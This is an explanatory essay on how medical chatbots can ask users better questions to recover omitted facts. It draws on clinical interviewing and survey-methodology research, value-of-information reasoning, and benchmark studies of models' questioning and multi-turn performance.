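People seem to fear both another person's judgement and a company's records. A chatbot removes much of the first fear but adds the second. A teenager ashamed of a rash may tell ChatGPT about it but never the family doctor, while a pilot who has had a seizure may tell neither. *SIM-UT* (2026), which tests medical chatbots on simulated users, allows for such differences by considering symptoms that a person might hide from a clinician but accidentally mention in a chat about diet or exercise.

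### What a better question can recover

Whether a question can recover a missing fact depends on why the user left it out. The user may be ready to give it, may need to find it out, or may be determined to keep it private. None of these studies counts how many omissions are of each kind. However, participants in the Oxford trial had the symptoms written out for them, with nothing to measure and no secrets of their own to protect, and about half of their first messages were still incomplete. Many omissions must therefore be of facts that people would readily give.

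How quickly the man's headache began is one of those facts. He knows the answer, has no reason to hide it and can type it in two seconds. In the first Google study, ten people used a chatbot that only asked questions for its first four turns, and all ten answered. In the next study, the chatbot placed its questions less consistently, within longer answers, and only one person in ten replied to them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one thought they were rhetorical. Asking can recover this kind of fact almost completely if the question is about the right thing and the user sees that it needs an answer.

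Users can't report other facts until they check or measure them. A father says that his daughter feels hot, but he hasn't taken her temperature. A simulated patient in *SIM-UT*, applying for a breathing-rehabilitation programme in India, is vague about which medicines they take. Asking again would produce another vague answer. The chatbot has to tell the user to copy the name and dose from the packet, and the user then has to come back with them.

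People leave out details especially often when they ask on someone else's behalf. A mother can't feel whether her son's neck is stiff, so she has to go and ask him to put his chin on his chest. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data were about a dependent, compared with 1% of men's. The gap was smaller in Pakistan and Brazil, and there was none in India.

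Asking a better question is only a first step. When a model asks for a temperature, some families have no thermometer and some people will guess rather than get up to check, so the model gets a guess that looks like a measurement. It helps to ask how the user knows, and to say what to do if they can't find out.

Questions work least well when the user doesn't want to disclose the answer. Suppose the man took cocaine on his night out, which makes a brain bleed more likely. If the chatbot asks about drugs, he may ignore the question or say no. A false denial is worse than silence because it may lead the model to rule something out. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) compares how assistants treat simulated users with different personalities. A forthcoming caregiver volunteered a child's allergies and a previous parasitic disease, but when the user was private and hurried, the assistant supplied the plan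 the user wanted and never got some of the history. The paper recommends briefly explaining why the questions matter, then asking only a few. That seems sensible, but instructions determine how much simulated users hide, so the comparison can't show whether an explanation would persuade a real person to answer.

The chatbot can help the man even if he doesn't disclose his drug use. It can tell him that a severe headache after taking cocaine or a similar drug needs emergency care, and that he should go now if this applies to him. This leaves more to the man, because he must recognize that the warning applies to him, and the chatbot can't check whether he has.

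## What research on medical and survey interviews shows about asking

Doctors have always had patients who don't know which facts matter, and medical schools teach students to ask questions in an order that helps bring those facts out. Much of this training follows the Calgary-Cambridge guide. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a summary report* lists the guide's six steps as initiating the consultation, gathering information, providing structure, building a relationship, explaining and planning, and closing.

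Most of the asking happens near the start. Marvel, Epstein and colleagues (1999), in *Soliciting the Patient’s Agenda*, note that most textbooks tell doctors to hear all of a patient's concerns before exploring any one of them, and only then to move on to focused questions. With the man who has the headache, the sequence might run like this:

| Step | What the doctor might say | What it can catch |
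|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What's brought you in?" | The problem as he sees it, before the doctor's own guess shapes it |
| Uninterrupted account | (listens) | Details that nobody would think to ask about |
| Full list of concerns | "Is there something else?" | A problem he was saving for the end, which may be the serious one |
| Narrowing questions | "How long did the pain take to reach its worst?" | Facts he doesn't know are important |
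| Danger signs | "Is your neck stiff? Did you pass out?" | A rare, dangerous cause behind a likely harmless one |
| Ideas and worries | "What do you think it might be?" | A theory that has coloured his account, or a fear that will decide what he does |
| Summary | "So it hit you at about eleven, within a minute. Is that right?" | Misunderstandings, and facts he remembers on hearing the rest |

The order of questions matters because each one gives the patient an idea of what the doctor wants to hear. If the doctor opens with "How much did you drink?", the patient learns that the conversation is about drinking and may never mention a problem with his neck.

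### How often the patient's account is enough

A medical history is the patient's account of the problem and their answers to the doctor's questions. A chatbot can take a history but can't examine anyone, so its usefulness depends partly on how often a history is enough to make the diagnosis.

In *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975), doctors at a hospital outpatient clinic wrote down a diagnosis for each new patient at set stages. Two months later, the researchers compared these notes with the final diagnosis. In 66 of 80 patients, the doctor had reached the final diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history. The physical examination helped in seven patients, and laboratory tests in another seven. *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical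 examination and investigations* (2000) repeated the exercise in India, where the history led to the diagnosis in 77 of 98 patients.

These figures somewhat overstate what the history contributes. Hampton's doctors started with a letter from a general practitioner, and in 37 of the 80 patients the final diagnosis was the practitioner's own. They could also see whether the patient was pale or out of breath while they listened. The figures also exclude 40 other patients referred for high blood pressure, because a measurement had already established that diagnosis. Including them, a physical sign supplied or changed the diagnosis in about 47 of 120 patients. That share is probably too high for most clinics, because this one had a special interest in blood pressure, but it shows how much the result depends on which patients a clinic sees.

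Hampton and colleagues warn against applying their result beyond non-urgent patients with specific complaints, since physical signs may be decisive in an emergency. The figure of 66 in 80 therefore does not apply to the man with the headache.

After taking the history, the clinic's doctors also predicted which of five courses the patient's care would take, ranging from a return to the general practitioner to admission to hospital. They got 60 of 80 right, fewer than they had diagnosed correctly, which surprised the researchers. The models in the Oxford trial also did worse on care than on diagnosis, by a much wider margin. For both doctors and models, knowing what is wrong with a patient seems to settle only part of the decision about care.

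*The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* looked at when the right diagnosis first occurs to a doctor. Doctors often thought of it with very limited information, and the examination and quick laboratory tests did more to eliminate the alternatives than to produce the right idea. This suggests that a chatbot could also use questions to rule out possibilities. In the Oxford trial, a question that removed two harmless suggestions from the model's list might have helped users more than one that added another possibility.

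### Letting people finish

Doctors often don't follow the textbook order. Beckman and Frankel reported in 1984 that doctors redirected patients after an average of 18 seconds, and that only 1 of 52 redirected patients completed their list of concerns. Most of those visits were with doctors in training at a single inner-city practice, so Marvel and colleagues, including Beckman, analysed 264 visits to 29 experienced family doctors. The average time before redirection rose only to 23 seconds, and patients finished their opening statement in 28% of visits.

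In *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda*, Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues analysed 112 visits from trials of decision aids. The doctors asked about the patient's concerns in only 40 visits, and in 27 of those they then interrupted the patient after a median of 11 seconds.

Many of these doctors interrupted less rudely than the word suggests. In all three studies, even a sympathetic "Tell me more about your pain" counted as an interruption if the patient hadn't finished, because it steers the conversation towards the complaint the patient happened to mention first. Three-quarters of the redirections that Marvel and colleagues recorded came after the patient had raised only one concern.

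Most patients don't talk for long when doctors let them finish, and doctors probably interrupt because they expect a longer account. For *Length of patient's monologue, rate of completion, and relation to other components* (2004), Rabinowitz, Luzzati and colleagues filmed eight family doctors in Israel on two days. At the start of the second day, each doctor received a note asking them not to interrupt until the patient had finished. Twice as many patients completed their account, but the average account grew only from 26 to 28 seconds (the median from 15 to 21), and the visits didn't get longer. There was no control group, and six of the eight doctors produced the whole increase. Patients talk longer in specialist clinics. Wolf Langewitz and colleagues timed 335 patients of 14 doctors in Switzerland, and most finished within two minutes, according to HealthDay's *Give Me Two Minutes, Doc*.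 Rabinowitz and colleagues put the Swiss average at about 90 seconds.

Singh Ospina and colleagues report a much shorter time, a median of 6 seconds for patients who were not interrupted. Mohammed and Yeung (2019), in *Physicians Interrupting Patients*, object that if patients need 6 seconds and doctors interrupt at 11, at least half of the patients should already have finished. But the 11-second median comes from a different group, the patients who were interrupted. A patient who says "just here for my results" finishes before anyone can interrupt, while a patient with a long story is still talking at 11 seconds. The 6-second figure comes from 13 visits, and the researchers suspect that many of those patients were saying they had no concerns, so it is very weak evidence of how long a worried person needs.

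There is less evidence for letting people finish than for asking them at all. In Marvel's recordings, patients brought up a new concern late in the visit 35% of the time when the doctor had not asked for their concerns, and 15% of the time when the doctor had. The rate was 16% among patients who finished their opening statement and 23% among those who didn't, a difference small enough to be due to chance. None of these studies checked whether doctors made better diagnoses after listening longer.

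### Asking for the rest

An open question at the start doesn't reliably produce a full list of the patient's concerns. *Agenda setting and visit openings in primary care visits* examined visits by patients taking opioids for chronic pain. Almost half began with a broad open question and then went straight into the first topic. The doctors, all still in training, established a full agenda in only 11% of visits. In the Marvel and Singh Ospina recordings, doctors most often cut a patient's account short by asking a closed question. Closed questions fit better later, when the doctor knows which fact is missing.

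A small change in a doctor's wording can help patients raise all their concerns. In *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007) had 224 patients with an acute problem write down everything they wanted to discuss before seeing one of 20 family doctors. Each doctor saw four patients as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned the doctor one of two questions to ask after patients had described their main complaint: "Is there *anything* else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "*something* else".

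Asking with "something" eliminated 78% of unmet concerns, those that patients had written down but the visit never dealt with. The researchers couldn't distinguish the results of asking with "anything" from those of usual visits. Neither question made visits longer. Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something" and 53% to "anything", according to *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary by the US agency that funded the study. "Anything" probably drew fewer yeses because English speakers use "any" mostly in negative sentences ("I haven't any"), which biases the question towards a no.

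The result has limited scope because these patients had just written down their concerns. They knew what they wanted to say and needed only an opening to say it. The man with the headache hasn't considered how quickly it began, so he could truthfully answer "no, that's everything". He would need a direct question about how the pain began.

### Making sure both sides mean the same thing

A direct question can still fail if the person understands a word differently from the person asking. Survey researchers have studied this more carefully than doctors have, because official statistics depend on it. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, take the example of a US government survey that asks people whether they had more than one job last week. A babysitter who works for several families can't tell whether she has one job or several. (Officially,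 she has one.)

Under the strictest rules for survey interviews, the interviewer may not explain what a question means, because an explanation in the interviewer's own words might influence the answer. If a respondent asks, the interviewer repeats the question or says "whatever it means to you". In conversational interviewing, a rival method, the interviewer says whatever is necessary for the respondent to understand the question as its designers intended.

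Schober and Conrad (1997), in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error*, compared standardized and conversational interviewing in a laboratory. Professional interviewers telephoned people who answered on behalf of fictional characters, so the researchers knew the right answers. When the character's situation clearly fit the question, as with a babysitter who worked for one family, accuracy was almost perfect under both methods. When the fit was unclear, as with a babysitter who worked for several families, conversational interviewing raised accuracy by almost 60 percent. Conversational interviewing also took more than three times as long.

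Many people never ask an interviewer what a question means. Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004), in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, added groups in which interviewers explained a term only when asked. Answers were more accurate than with no explanation, and most accurate when interviewers also explained a term whenever they suspected that someone needed it. Two of the five groups came from the 1997 experiment, so this study is more an extension of it than an independent check.

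When interviewers waited for a request, many unclear cases went without a definition. Half of the study's questions had an unclear fit by design. Interviewers who waited gave a definition for 27% of all questions, so they could have helped with at most about 55% of the unclear cases (27.3 / 50). Interviewers who could also volunteer a definition gave one for 57% of questions, so they explained some terms to people who had no trouble with them.

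Conrad and Schober also tested the method on people's real lives, which might have fitted the questions more neatly than the researchers' invented ones. They had 227 people across the United States answer the same ten questions twice, about a week apart. The first interview was strict for everyone, and the second was conversational for a random half. People who had a conversational second interview changed their answers more often than the others did, and the purchases they listed fitted the official definitions better. The researchers had no records to check the answers against, so they didn't measure accuracy directly, but unclear cases were evidently common enough to matter. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects*, found that conversational interviewing produced better answers in a national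 face-to-face survey. It caused little increase in how much the answers depended on the interviewer, which had been a concern about letting interviewers talk more freely.

Medical questions are full of words that, like "job", the person answering may understand differently from the person asking. If a doctor asks the man whether his headache was sudden, he may say no because he had felt rough all evening before the pain peaked within a minute in the taxi. The doctor means how quickly the pain peaked. Neither of them would notice the misunderstanding, and the false "no" would count against the one urgent diagnosis.

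### How the chatbots did as interviewers

The chatbots in the Oxford trial rarely asked questions, even ambiguous ones. Amelung and colleagues rated 12 of the trial's conversations for structuring, which was the models' main weakness, and for sensitivity to the patient's feelings, absence of hostility, and non-intrusiveness. Non-intrusiveness covers leaving people room to decide while drawing them into the discussion. The models were almost always polite, and they made recommendations instead of giving orders. But they seldom drew users in, and they often expressed sympathy at the wrong time. A model would express sympathy about the first complaint, then mention a frightening diagnosis without a word of comfort.

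One of the better-rated conversations shows that a pleasant manner doesn't guarantee good help. A participant said they had a pain in their tummy. The model expressed sympathy, asked whether they had eaten something that disagreed with them or felt stressed, and suggested working out the cause together. Models rarely asked for information like this before suggesting a cause. The participant ignored both questions but gave more useful details: the pain was bad, lasted up to an hour and seemed to follow big meals. The model attributed the pain to overeating and suggested smaller meals and a walk. When the participant agreed to try this, the model sent an empty reply, and the participant had to ask whether to see a doctor.

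Both of the model's questions suggested a harmless cause. Neither covered where the pain was or how often it came back, which a doctor would want to know before choosing between indigestion and gallstones. Yet the raters gave the conversation good marks for sensitivity and for involving the user. A developer who judged it by the number of questions or by friendliness would have thought it a success.

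Amelung and colleagues didn't test doctors on the same cases, so their ratings compare the models with an ideal. Real doctors often fall short of that ideal too, as the recordings of interrupted patients show. Language models also don't inevitably interview poorly. Amelung and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a model trained for medical conversations showed better patient-centred communication than doctors did.

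### An order of questions for a text assistant

A text assistant can't simply copy the doctor's sequence, because its user has to type every answer and may leave after any reply. The order below adapts the sequence to those conditions. It is a conjecture as a whole, though several of its steps are based on experiments with people.

1. Ask for an account before answering. The evidence from doctors carries over in part. Nobody can interrupt a person who is typing, but an assistant that fully answers the first sentence it receives does much the same as the doctor who seizes on the first complaint. Typing is the main difference. At 150 words a minute, a 28-second spoken account is about 70 words long, roughly four times the average message in HealthChat-11K. A doctor can also draw out more by nodding or murmuring. In *Can teaching agenda-setting skills to physicians improve clinical interaction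 quality*, one doctor recalled a patient who revealed something very important "only after the third 'uh-huh'". The assistant has no equivalent, so it has to say what a useful account contains, such as when the trouble began and how it has changed since.

The nearest evidence on typed accounts comes from *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form*, which describes an online form for patients to complete before seeing a general practitioner. Completion after a text message rose from 15% at the first practice to 50% at the third. Good design evidently matters, but half of the patients at the third practice still didn't fill in the form. It worked best for people who were comfortable with technology and had hidden worries.

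2. Ask about danger signs in the first reply. Doctors can leave these until later because the patient will still be in the room in five minutes. More than half of the conversations in HealthChat-11K ended after a single reply, so a danger question in the second reply would have come too late for most users. The reply should also say what to do if the answer is yes, in case the user never comes back: "Did the pain reach its worst within a few minutes, or is your neck stiff? If so, get emergency help now." Moving this step forward is a conjecture, and it has a cost, since an early question about strokes or bleeds may alarm people or narrow what they say next. With a severe headache the trade is clearly worth making. With a sore toe it probably isn't.

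3. Ask whether there is something else. "Something" costs no more to write than "anything", so an assistant might as well use it, but whether the effect survives in text is a guess. The doctors in the experiment had instructions to look directly at the patient as they asked, as *Findings from a feasibility study* describes, and a patient may find it harder to brush off a person than a line on a screen. The effect also depends on a feature of English, and an assistant that works in forty languages can't assume that each has a matching pair of words.

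4. Ask narrowing questions that explain themselves. This step has the best claim to carry over. The laboratory experiments of 1997 and 2004 took place by telephone, so those interviewers couldn't see a puzzled face either. They could hear hesitation, however, which an assistant can't, and that is a reason to build the explanation into the question from the start. "Did it go from nothing to its worst within a minute or so?" is better than "Was it sudden?" The extra interview time should matter less in writing, because most people read a short explanation in a few seconds, though they may skip a long one. An assistant can also watch for people who respond to a yes-or-no question with a story. In the 2004 experiment, a respondent who said "Well, I babysit for two families" had not technically asked for help, and the interviewers who waited for explicit requests had to let it pass. An assistant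 should treat such a reply as a sign that the question didn't fit. How to choose which fact to ask about is a separate calculation.

5. Ask what the user thinks is wrong and what worries them. This is standard teaching, but its value in a chat is a conjecture. The leading questions in HealthChat-11K are a good reason to try it. If the man says he is sure it's a hangover, the assistant knows which belief its advice will have to overcome. It should ask this after collecting the facts, because a model that tends to agree with its user may otherwise adopt the hangover too, and choose its questions to match.

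6. Summarise the facts and ask for corrections before concluding. A written summary has one advantage over a spoken one, because the user can reread it and compare it with a medicine packet or an earlier message. Whether people would read it that carefully is unknown. A summary of the user's facts is also different from checking that the user has understood the advice, for which doctors have other methods. The consultation then closes with safety-netting, which means telling the patient what to do if the problem persists or gets worse. A doctor can say "come back and see me". An assistant has to name somewhere else to go and, as Amelung and colleagues point out, that changes what good safety-netting looks like.

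Good questions can't replace an examination. Six of Hampton's patients had their diagnosis changed after an examination, and all six had heart or circulation problems. One seemed to be suffering the effects of high blood pressure until the doctor examined them and found a narrowed heart valve. In eight patients, the doctor had almost no idea what was wrong after taking the history. An examination settled two of these cases and a laboratory test settled another, but the other five still had no definite physical cause two months later. An assistant that has asked sensible questions and still can't tell what is wrong may gain little from asking more, and should direct the user to someone who can examine them.

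## Choosing the next question and deciding when to answer

Even with a sensible interview order, an assistant has to choose which fact to ask about next and recognize when it knows enough to answer. Value-of-information theory, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966), gives a rule for both. A question is worth asking if the answer could change the advice and the expected improvement exceeds the burden of asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that information has no value if no possible answer would change what the assistant believes or what it should do next.

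### What a question is worth

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that the man's headache has a serious cause. On an arbitrary scale of harm, missing a serious case counts as 100, a needless emergency visit as 5, and a right decision as 0, so one missed case is as bad as 20 needless visits.

If the assistant has to advise him now, telling him to stay at home has an expected loss of 5 (0.05 × 100), and sending him to hospital has an expected loss of 4.75 (0.95 × 5). It should therefore send him to hospital, although the difference is small.

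Now suppose the model can ask whether the pain reached its worst within a minute. The answer is yes for 90% of people with a serious cause (the question's sensitivity) and no for 90% of people without one (its specificity). Among 1,000 people like him, 50 have a serious cause, of whom 45 say yes and 5 say no. Of the other 950, 95 say yes and 855 say no. A yes therefore raises the chance of a serious cause to 32% (45 of 140), and a no lowers it to 0.6% (5 of 860). The best advice is to go in after a yes and stay at home after a no.

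| Policy | Needless visits per 1,000 people | Missed cases per 1,000 people | Expected cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays at home | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Everyone goes in | 950 | 0 | 4.75 |
| One question; go in after a yes | 95 | 5 | 0.975 |
| Two questions; go in after any yes | 180.5 | 0.5 | 0.9525 |

One question lowers the expected loss from 4.75 to 0.975, so it is worth asking if the burden on the user is less than 3.775. The burden includes the time the question takes, the worry it causes and the chance that the user gives up. All of the gain comes from avoiding needless visits. Five people with a serious cause who would otherwise have gone in now stay at home. A designer who finds that unacceptable has set the loss from a missed case too low.

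In general:

value of a question = expected cost of the best advice now − expected cost of the best advice after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers

*Value of Information* (2026) uses the same formula, with benefits in place of losses, to decide when an AI agent should ask its user a question. It also subtracts a fixed penalty for each question.

A question is most useful when the decision is close. Here the best advice switches from staying home to going to hospital when the probability of a serious cause reaches 4.8% (5/105), and the man's starting probability is just above that. If he had also mentioned a stiff neck, and the probability were 50%, the same question could not change the advice, because even a "no" would leave a 10% chance. The assistant should then send him to hospital without asking.

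A question can also be very informative and still have no value. The man may badly want to know whether he has a migraine or a hangover, but if he should stay at home either way, the answer doesn't affect where he should go. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant, REVOIR, that asks only when the value of asking, after subtracting a penalty for asking, is higher than the value of acting at once. The researchers compare it with a version that looks for the most informative question instead.

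The question's value also depends on how well people understand it. If ambiguous wording means only 60% of people with a serious cause say yes, the value falls from 3.775 to 2.275. Explaining what "sudden" means is therefore worth 1.5 in this example, or nearly a third of a needless visit.

### When to stop asking

A second, equally accurate question is worth far less. If the man has already said yes, it is worth nothing, because even a no would only cancel out the yes and return the probability to 5%, at which he should still go in. If he has said no, a second question is worth about 0.026, because it occasionally reveals a serious case that the first one missed.

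Suppose a needless visit takes four hours. The first question is then worth three hours of the man's time, and if he answers no, the second is worth about 75 seconds. At each turn, the assistant asks the question whose value most exceeds its burden. If no question is worth its burden, the assistant stops asking and answers.

The example assumes that a mistake in one answer doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. If "Was it sudden?" followed "Did it peak within a minute?", its answer would mostly repeat the first, so the second question would be worth even less. A question about a different sign, such as a stiff neck, is a better second choice.

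The stopping rule can also fail because it considers only one question at a time. Suppose a missed case counts as a loss of 1,000, which is probably more realistic for a brain bleed. The best advice is now to go to hospital if the chance of a serious cause is above 0.5%, and a single no still leaves a 0.6% chance. The man should go whatever he answers, so the first question has no value on its own, and the rule sends everyone to hospital, with an expected loss of 4.75. If the assistant instead asks both questions and keeps people at home only after two noes, the expected loss is 1.40. Similarly, one no on a list of danger signs rarely rules out an emergency, but a no to every item may, so the assistant has to value the list as a whole.

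Each additional question is another chance for error. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) had six recent models play a guessing game in which one copy of a model identifies a paragraph by asking another copy yes-or-no questions. Results for the five best models fit a success rate of 92.8% per question, so a ten-question game would end correctly about 47% of the time (0.928¹⁰). The copy asking the questions can't tell when an answer is wrong, so it keeps reasoning from it. But the game allows only the minimum number of questions, whereas an assistant can ask another to check an earlier answer.

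### Whether models ask

Models may know a lot of medicine and still be poor at choosing questions. *MEDIQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned multiple-choice medical exam questions into conversations. The model started with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and could question a simulated patient before answering. The models of the time never asked questions unless the instructions offered the option, and usually didn't even then. When offered the option, they were on average 11.3% less accurate than when they answered at once from the same limited information.

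GPT-3.5 often repeated questions or asked about things missing from the patient's record, and the useless replies stayed in the conversation. When the researchers removed the repeats and rewrote the exchange as a paragraph, accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points, making the model more accurate than when it answered immediately. The model had obtained useful facts but couldn't use them well in conversation form.

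The most successful remedy separated the decision to ask from the choice of question. The model rated its confidence on a five-point scale and explained the rating, and the system combined three of these ratings before deciding whether to ask. With GPT-3.5, this closed about half of the accuracy gap between limited and full information. It helped the larger Llama 3 model much less, raising its accuracy from 58.5% to 60.9%, compared with 84.7% with the full record. In *AI Hospital*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) found an even wider gap with Chinese medical records. On diagnosis and treatment, models that had to question a simulated patient scored less than half as well as GPT-4 did with the whole record.

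Accuracy is a flawed measure of how well a model asks questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that one medium-sized model gets 60–70% of the MediQ cases right from the opening information alone. They therefore built problems in which they knew exactly which facts were missing, and checked whether a model had collected enough of them to determine the answer.

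The tested models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, detected that information was missing but underestimated how much. In logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated the number missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. They often stopped requesting facts before they had enough, which is the same mistake as stopping after one danger sign when only the whole list would settle the matter. Telling them how many facts were missing barely improved their choice of which to request. A poor first question did little harm if the model kept looking for relevant facts.

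Newer models ask questions more readily. *PSEBench* (2026) tested models on reports of patient-safety incidents, 1,362 of which lacked a necessary fact. GPT-5.5 and most of the Claude and Gemini models asked roughly one question per incomplete report. Models specialised for medicine almost never asked any. A small, older Llama model asked at least four questions about most of these reports but rarely identified the missing fact, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how well a model asks.

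AI models still struggle to choose the right question. In Ling (2026), *From Hindsight to Foresight*, GPT-5.5 diagnosed cases by requesting facts from a case file. In the main results, which cover only cases it could diagnose from the complete file, it was right 33.1% of the time after three requests. The same model then read the whole file, without the diagnosis, and picked the most useful facts. With three of those facts, it was right 73.5% of the time.

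Part of the gap came from wasted requests. 58.7% of requests produced a new fact, a quarter repeated an earlier one, and the rest matched nothing in the file. But when Ling gave the model only as many hindsight facts as its own requests had produced, the model still reached 63.0%. A list of the available facts didn't help it choose better, and it had reached only 52.5% after twelve requests.

Nobody knows which finding will be abnormal before asking about it, so even a perfect questioner would fall short of the hindsight standard of 73.5%. Part of the 40-point gap is therefore unavoidable. But a program that keeps a list of what the user has already said could prevent much of the repeated questioning.

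### Facts that arrive over several messages

A model can also go wrong after asking the right question and getting the right answer from the user. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions for tasks such as programming and school mathematics into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In one problem, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60 and that two melt every 15 minutes.

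Fifteen models did 39% worse on average when they received an instruction in pieces over multiple messages than when they received it all in one. Rewording wasn't the cause, because the models kept 95% of their original performance when a single message listed the same pieces. Their best attempts became only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. Splitting the instruction over just two messages was enough to cause the problem.

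Laban and Hayashi found that models often answered before they had the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on their earlier answers. An adviser that has already told the man he is probably hung over may likewise try to fit the stiff neck he mentions next into that explanation. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models can still do the tasks but misread what the user wants. Both explanations imply that a model's early guess is likely to be wrong.

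Newer models have improved, but the problem remains. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, scoring performance from 0 to 1. Spreading the facts over several messages lowered GPT-4o's score by 0.193, Grok 4.5's by 0.164 and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 0.137. The researchers then replaced each model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final reply again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 51% of the failed replies but made 15% of the successful ones fail. A model's own earlier replies are therefore part of the cause, but deleting them all is a crude remedy because some of them help.

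Conversation can reduce accuracy even when it adds no new information. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on four of the same kinds of task. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% with one message to 55.4% with several. It fell a further 4.4 points when two extra messages clarified a requirement without changing it, and 8.1 points when the user instead proposed a change and then rejected it. A patient might do something similar by writing "maybe it's my new tablets" and then remembering that he stopped taking them in March.

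Each exchange may therefore make the model worse at using the facts it already has, an effect the calculation above left out. On programming tasks, though, GPT-5.6 Luna's performance fell only from 96% to 93%.

The evidence from medicine is similar but less clear. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real threads of patients' questions, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on later ones. The drop may simply reflect harder follow-up questions. *VeriDx* (2026) reports that models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave plausible diagnoses from complete cases but reasoned markedly worse when findings arrived in stages, even though each stage contained enough information for a sensible judgement.

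Restating the facts is a simple partial remedy. On four of Laban and Hayashi's tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the full instruction and 59.1% when the instruction was split across several messages. Repeating all the pieces in a final message raised the score to 76.6%, while repeating everything so far in every message raised it only to 65.3%. Laban and Hayashi consider the final restatement unrealistic because nobody knows in advance which user message will be the last. An assistant could avoid this problem by writing the summary itself just before it gives its conclusion. The summary might contain mistakes, which is another reason to let the user correct it.

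### Training models to ask

Google's Wayfinding AI is a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that researchers instructed and further trained to ask users for details. They ran four studies with 163 participants to guide its design or test it. In the first study, one prototype answered at once and another asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight of ten people preferred the one that asked questions first.

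In the largest study, 130 people discussed their own health questions with both the Wayfinding AI and the standard model, in random order and without knowing which was which. The Wayfinding AI asked a specific question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the standard model. *Towards Better Health Conversations* reports that participants preferred the Wayfinding AI for its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, its understanding of their goals and how well it tailored the conversation to them. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which one they would choose next time.

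The study measured people's preferences but not whether they made better decisions. The Oxford trial's survey of GPT-4o users showed that preference is weak evidence of good advice. The Wayfinding AI also displayed its questions separately from its answers, so the study can't show how much of the preference was due to the layout.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) takes a more general approach. Training usually rewards a model for each reply on its own, which favours answering immediately. CollabLLM's method simulates how the conversation might continue and rewards a reply for the eventual result, so a useful question can be rewarded more than a hasty answer. In a study with 201 people who used the model to write documents, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%. This is an easier test than giving medical advice, because users can see what is wrong with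 a draft, which the man with the headache can't do with a diagnosis.

Training can also help models use facts that arrive gradually. Chen and colleagues trained four smaller models to answer at the end of a conversation as they would have if one message had contained all the information. Their average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 51.1%.

Some specialised medical systems question patients much better than ordinary chatbots do. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's AMIE, which takes medical histories by text, performed about as well as physicians in consultations with actors. The paper adds that such tests measure whether the system reaches a sound conclusion from what the patient reports.

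A study in *Science* in October 2026 evaluated Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which chooses both questions and medical tests. The answers to its questions came from a case file, whereas a patient may misunderstand a question, forget a medicine or stop replying after one message. Such a test can show how well a system uses reliable answers, but not how much of that skill it would keep in a conversation with a patient.

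### Answering past what the model knows

A model may also answer as if it knew something that nobody has told it. Bali and colleagues studied this with 73 patients having Mohs surgery for skin cancer. While waiting for a surgeon to close their wounds, the patients practised a 14-step dressing procedure on a mock wound and could ask a voice assistant questions. The assistant, which a researcher secretly operated, could not see the patients.

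Fifty-seven of the patients asked 171 questions, of which 160 needed a reply. Knowing the procedure wasn't enough to answer 42% of those. A patient who asked "Is this the tape?" needed someone to identify the object in their hand, and another wanted to know whether a dressing they had cut was the right size.

The researchers then gave the questions to seven language models, with the dialogue so far but no pictures. The models often confirmed things they couldn't see. When a patient asked whether a packet was Vaseline, Claude Haiku 4.5 said it appeared to be and told them to open it. The expert had replied that the Vaseline came in a labelled packet, which let the patient check.

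Giving the models more information reduced their errors but also introduced new ones. The average share of faulty replies fell from 68% with the dialogue alone to 63% with the full procedure, and to 55% with the procedure and a clinical handout. But with the full procedure, six of the seven models more often told patients to move on before there was any sign they had finished the current step. One patient, removing gauze from the mock wound, asked only whether to throw it away, and the model added that they should now wash the wound. Knowing the next step made the model more likely to mention it, but the procedure contained no information about whether the patient was ready.

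The effect was small. In 1,197 pairs of replies, adding the procedure introduced this error 35 times and removed it 7 times. The procedure did more good than harm overall, but in advice about symptoms the same mistake could be serious. An assistant that knows the usual advice for a migraine may suggest painkillers and a dark room before establishing that the man has a migraine.

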